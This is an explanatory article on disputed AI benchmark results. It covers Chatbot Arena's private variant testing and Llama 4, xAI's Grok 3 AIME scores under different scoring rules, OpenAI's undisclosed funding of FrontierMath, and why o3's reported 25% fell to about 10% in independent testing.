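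The organizers' other main argument was that real variants differ in quality, so the benchmark serves its purpose if testing helps a developer find its best model. This is a good argument when customers get the winning variant and voters' preferences are a fair measure of quality. Llama 4 didn't meet the first condition, because Meta released a different version from the one it tested. It may not have met the second either, because Meta had tuned the tested variant to please voters.

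Willison made a related complaint in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). The site had answered that it published a score only for the model a company released, so companies couldn't simply report the highest score from testing. Willison pointed out that a company could still use the test scores to choose which model to release. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model stating how many variants its maker had tried and how they had scored.

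Some of the other disagreements were partly about definitions. The organizers objected to the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's later version attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models that can be downloaded but are otherwise less open. These add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree. The organizers also said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants. But in the same reply they promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests that some developers could reasonably have missed it.

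Access to the site's data could be a more lasting advantage than luck. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. To test the effect of such data, they trained three versions of a small model with different shares of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model, while the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on the exam-style test MMLU didn't improve, so training on Arena data can make a model much better at the site's kind of prompt without raising its score on a general knowledge test. The organizers correctly replied that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a rating from human voters would rise.

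Several of the paper's authors, including the lead author, worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They say they began the study because they suspected the site was showing Cohere's model to voters too rarely. They disclosed this in the paper, and other authors came from universities including Stanford and Princeton. Cohere's interest is a reason to be cautious about the largest estimates, such as the 100-point gain, but it matters less for the statistical argument, which anyone can check.

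### Arena as a business

According to Sacra, which tracks private companies, the site incorporated in April 2025, the same month as these disputes, and raised $100 million in May from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's assets. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reported that it raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round that valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

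Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. Ranking its own customers is a conflict of interest, although none of the studies discussed here found that paying customers received better ratings. The company now also measures factual accuracy and performance on longer tasks, which partly addresses the objection that votes reward answers that merely sound good.

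The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), address the Llama 4 problem directly. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Scores based on pre-release votes count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

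The rules on private testing have changed much less. Developers may still test several variants, limited only by the system's capacity, and Arena shares the results with them privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but Arena did neither.

First place can also depend on very few votes, even without private testing. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of an older Chatbot Arena dataset, changed which model ranked first. They searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would rarely have this effect. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied, which a numbered list doesn't show.

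Statisticians can correct for some of the luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly resamples a benchmark's results to estimate how much of the top score comes from having been picked as the highest, then subtracts that amount. The researchers checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half, and it removed most of the error. A similar correction for private variants would need to account for how many the developer had tried. Arena has that number for every model tested on its site, but its rules don't require Arena to publish it.

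## Two disputed mathematics scores: Grok 3 and o3

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so neat formatting can't raise a model's score as it can on Chatbot Arena, but extra attempts at each problem can. On February 19, 2025, xAI announced two reasoning models, Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini, and reported their scores on that year's AIME, which had come out a week earlier. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gave Grok 3's score as 93.3% at the "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which means that Grok 3 made 64 attempts at each problem and xAI counted its most common answer.

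An OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI was comparing this with a score of 86.6% that o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting, had earned with one attempt per problem. That figure came from MathArena, an independent group that tests models on competition problems. The newsletter Data Phoenix gave the scores under each rule:

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | Most common of 64 (cons@64) |
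|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not on xAI's chart |

When each model gets one attempt, Grok 3 goes from leading o3-mini-high by 6.7 points to trailing it by 9.3. Grok 3 mini also beats Grok 3 on one attempt and loses to it on 64. But the year's two AIME papers have only 30 problems in total, so 9.3 points is fewer than three problems. xAI also tested its own models, while MathArena tested OpenAI's. The figures clearly show that Grok 3's lead depended on the scoring rule, but they are weaker evidence that o3-mini-high was better at mathematics.

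Voting helps a model whose wrong answers are scattered and hurts one that keeps making the same mistake. Suppose, for example, that a model is asked how many ways five people can sit around a circular table, counting rotations as the same arrangement. The correct answer is 24. If the model gives that answer in 30% of its attempts and its wrong answers are spread across many different numbers, 24 will win the vote. If it instead ignores rotations and answers 120 in 60% of its attempts, 24 will almost always lose.

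Voting raised Grok 3's score by 16 points, or nearly five problems, so its mistakes on this exam seem to have been mostly scattered. The gain reflects a real ability, because the right answer was the most common one on 28 of the 30 problems. But a customer would have to run the model 64 times on each question to get that gain.

### What xAI's chart left out

The chart gave no cons@64 score for o3-mini-high, as Inside Telecom's *xAI's Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks* noted, so readers couldn't compare the two companies' models at 64 attempts. Critics also complained that the chart omitted the cost of the computation, according to AI CERTs. The consensus score took 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems, so it needed roughly 64 times the computation of a single pass.

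Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI had published cons@64 scores, but Data Phoenix pointed out that it had used them differently. OpenAI compared o3-mini-high on one attempt with its older model o1 on 64, and o3-mini-high still scored higher. xAI used the extra attempts to raise the score of the model it was promoting, so OpenAI's precedent doesn't justify the comparison.

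xAI did say that the 93.3% was a consensus score, and it published the pass@1 figures in the same announcement. As with Meta's unreleased version of Llama 4, a careful reader could find the relevant fact, but the headline comparison left a false impression. TechCrunch's article explained the mismatch in scoring rules, according to AI CERTs, which neither names Wiggers nor quotes a verdict. How harshly he judged xAI is therefore uncertain.

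xAI later paid Epoch AI to assess its next major model, Grok 4. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, the nonprofit disclosed the payment and still called some of xAI's charts misleading. One problem was that xAI had reported AIME scores for a version of the model that could run Python code. A question on the 2025 exam asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. No model had solved it without code, but a short program can simply count the triples. By then, models had solved all but four of the 105 problems on AIME and two similar tests at least once, so Epoch AI considered this type of exam nearly saturated.

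### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to be much harder and introduced it in November 2024, with unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Earlier models had solved no more than 2% of them when OpenAI announced on December 20 that o3 had solved 25.2%. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role and had expected Epoch AI to keep their problems to itself. Wiggers reported their complaints in January 2025.

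Epoch AI then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Epoch AI's fuller account, it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more systematically, and promised to tell future contributors about funding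 and data access before they took part.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nat McAleese, who worked at OpenAI, went further and said on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. A developer can benefit from a test without training on it by scoring each experimental version of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. Competitors couldn't do this with FrontierMath.

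Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without an independent test. He promised to test o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen and said the test would be "airtight", according to Montti in Search Engine Journal.

The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the held-out set was an illusion. If Epoch AI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could do the same once it had the questions. Glazer had said that OpenAI had no incentive to lie, but Romer replied that a technology company can profit from a lie that lasts only long enough to beat its rivals. Romer's argument shows that cheating was possible and perhaps tempting, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated.

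The philosopher Jason Branford and the AI researcher Angelie Kraft make a broader complaint that doesn't depend on whether anyone cheated. In *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), they say the deal "undermines the necessary conditions for meaningful and trustworthy benchmarking". They argue that high scores bring prestige and public trust, so a company rich enough to pay for a benchmark and get private access to it has an unfair advantage over its competitors. They concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

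Their argument about unfair access is convincing, because OpenAI could practice on problems that its rivals couldn't see. But their claim that such behavior "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" is too strong. Secret funding is a good reason to distrust a score until someone independent repeats the test, but the test can still be worth repeating.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Epoch AI published its own result on April 18, 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3. The released model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, which came out at the same time, scored between 15% and 19%, according to TechRepublic.

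Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between OpenAI's 25% on 180 problems and Epoch AI's 10% on 290. The standard error of a score p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about 3.2 points for OpenAI's result and 1.8 for Epoch AI's. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is roughly four times that, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

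Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible causes of the gap: a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute, and the different set of problems. The different problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set of 290 includes nearly all of the original 180, as seems likely. A score of 25% on the original set means about 45 correct answers, so o3 would have scored about 15% on the larger set even if it had failed all the added problems.

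There is better evidence for the other two causes. OpenAI reported that o3-mini-high solved 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Glazer's explanation that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could. Epoch AI's standard scaffold also lets models run Python, so access to the tool is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

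Epoch AI's settings may also have lowered models' scores. In November 2025, it made a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could read and write per problem, to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because more and more models were exceeding the old limit. It isn't clear whether o3 was one of them.

The o3 that OpenAI released was also a different model from the December version, which could use more test-time compute than OpenAI made available to customers. OpenAI confirmed the change, according to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reported.

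ARC Prize had tested both versions of o3 on the same puzzles. The December version scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with more. The released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. This drop looks much like the one on FrontierMath, but part of it may come from a difference in training. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the December version on 75% of the puzzle dataset but had not trained the released version directly on the puzzles.

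More compute and a different model probably explain most of the gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each contributed. Nobody outside the company has repeated the December test with the model used then.

Wiggers reportedly wrote that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later measured. TechRepublic drew on his article but doesn't mention this score, and The Decoder describes OpenAI's chart as comparing 2.0% for the previous best model with 25.2% for o3. If OpenAI did publish a lower score for a run with less computation, Epoch AI's result should have surprised people less, and an accusation of lying would be hard to support. Still, OpenAI promoted o3 with the 25% score, and the version customers got scored only about 10% in Epoch AI's test.

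Even an accurate score would have been hard to interpret. Based on the 25% score, Glazer had expected o3 to easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by a former Olympiad silver medalist, reported that o3-mini-high couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem despite scoring 32% on FrontierMath. A likely reason is that FrontierMath problems require a number or other answer that a program can check. A model can sometimes reach such an answer by calculation or a good guess, without the reasoning a proof would need.

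### Held-out results and the corrected benchmark

Epoch AI's 10% score for the released o3 is evidence against contamination. The public couldn't see the 290 problems, but OpenAI had solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. A model that had memorized those solutions should have scored far above 10%, so the released o3 almost certainly hadn't. The December version was trained differently, so it could still have memorized them. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published the airtight test of o3 that Glazer promised, so Romer was partly right to doubt that it would happen.

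There are held-out results for later OpenAI models. By then Epoch AI had added Tier 4, a set of 50 exceptionally difficult problems, to the original 300, which it calls Tiers 1–3. It scored GPT-5.4 Pro separately on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on those whose solutions it didn't:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
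| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If the model had benefited from leaked solutions, it should have done worse on the held-out problems in both rows. It did worse in the first row and better in the second, and neither difference is statistically significant. The Tier 4 result also partly addresses Romer's point, because Epoch AI withholds the questions as well as the solutions in that tier. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them held out.

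These samples are small. The first row has only 53 held-out problems, so a real advantage of ten points could easily go undetected. The results make large-scale cheating with these later models unlikely, but they can't show how OpenAI obtained 25% with a different model in December 2024.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after an audit that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors probably lowered both of o3's scores, so they don't help to explain the gap.

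All models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar. If OpenAI's models had memorized the faulty answers, their scores should have fallen relative to their rivals'. The similar ranking is weak evidence against contamination, because the overall scores combine problems that OpenAI could see with problems it couldn't.

In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic reached the top without privileged access to the problems, which only OpenAI has. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. By then, models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese news site Sina.

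A newer benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoids several of the problems behind these disputes. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There were no known solutions to leak when the test began, and every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.
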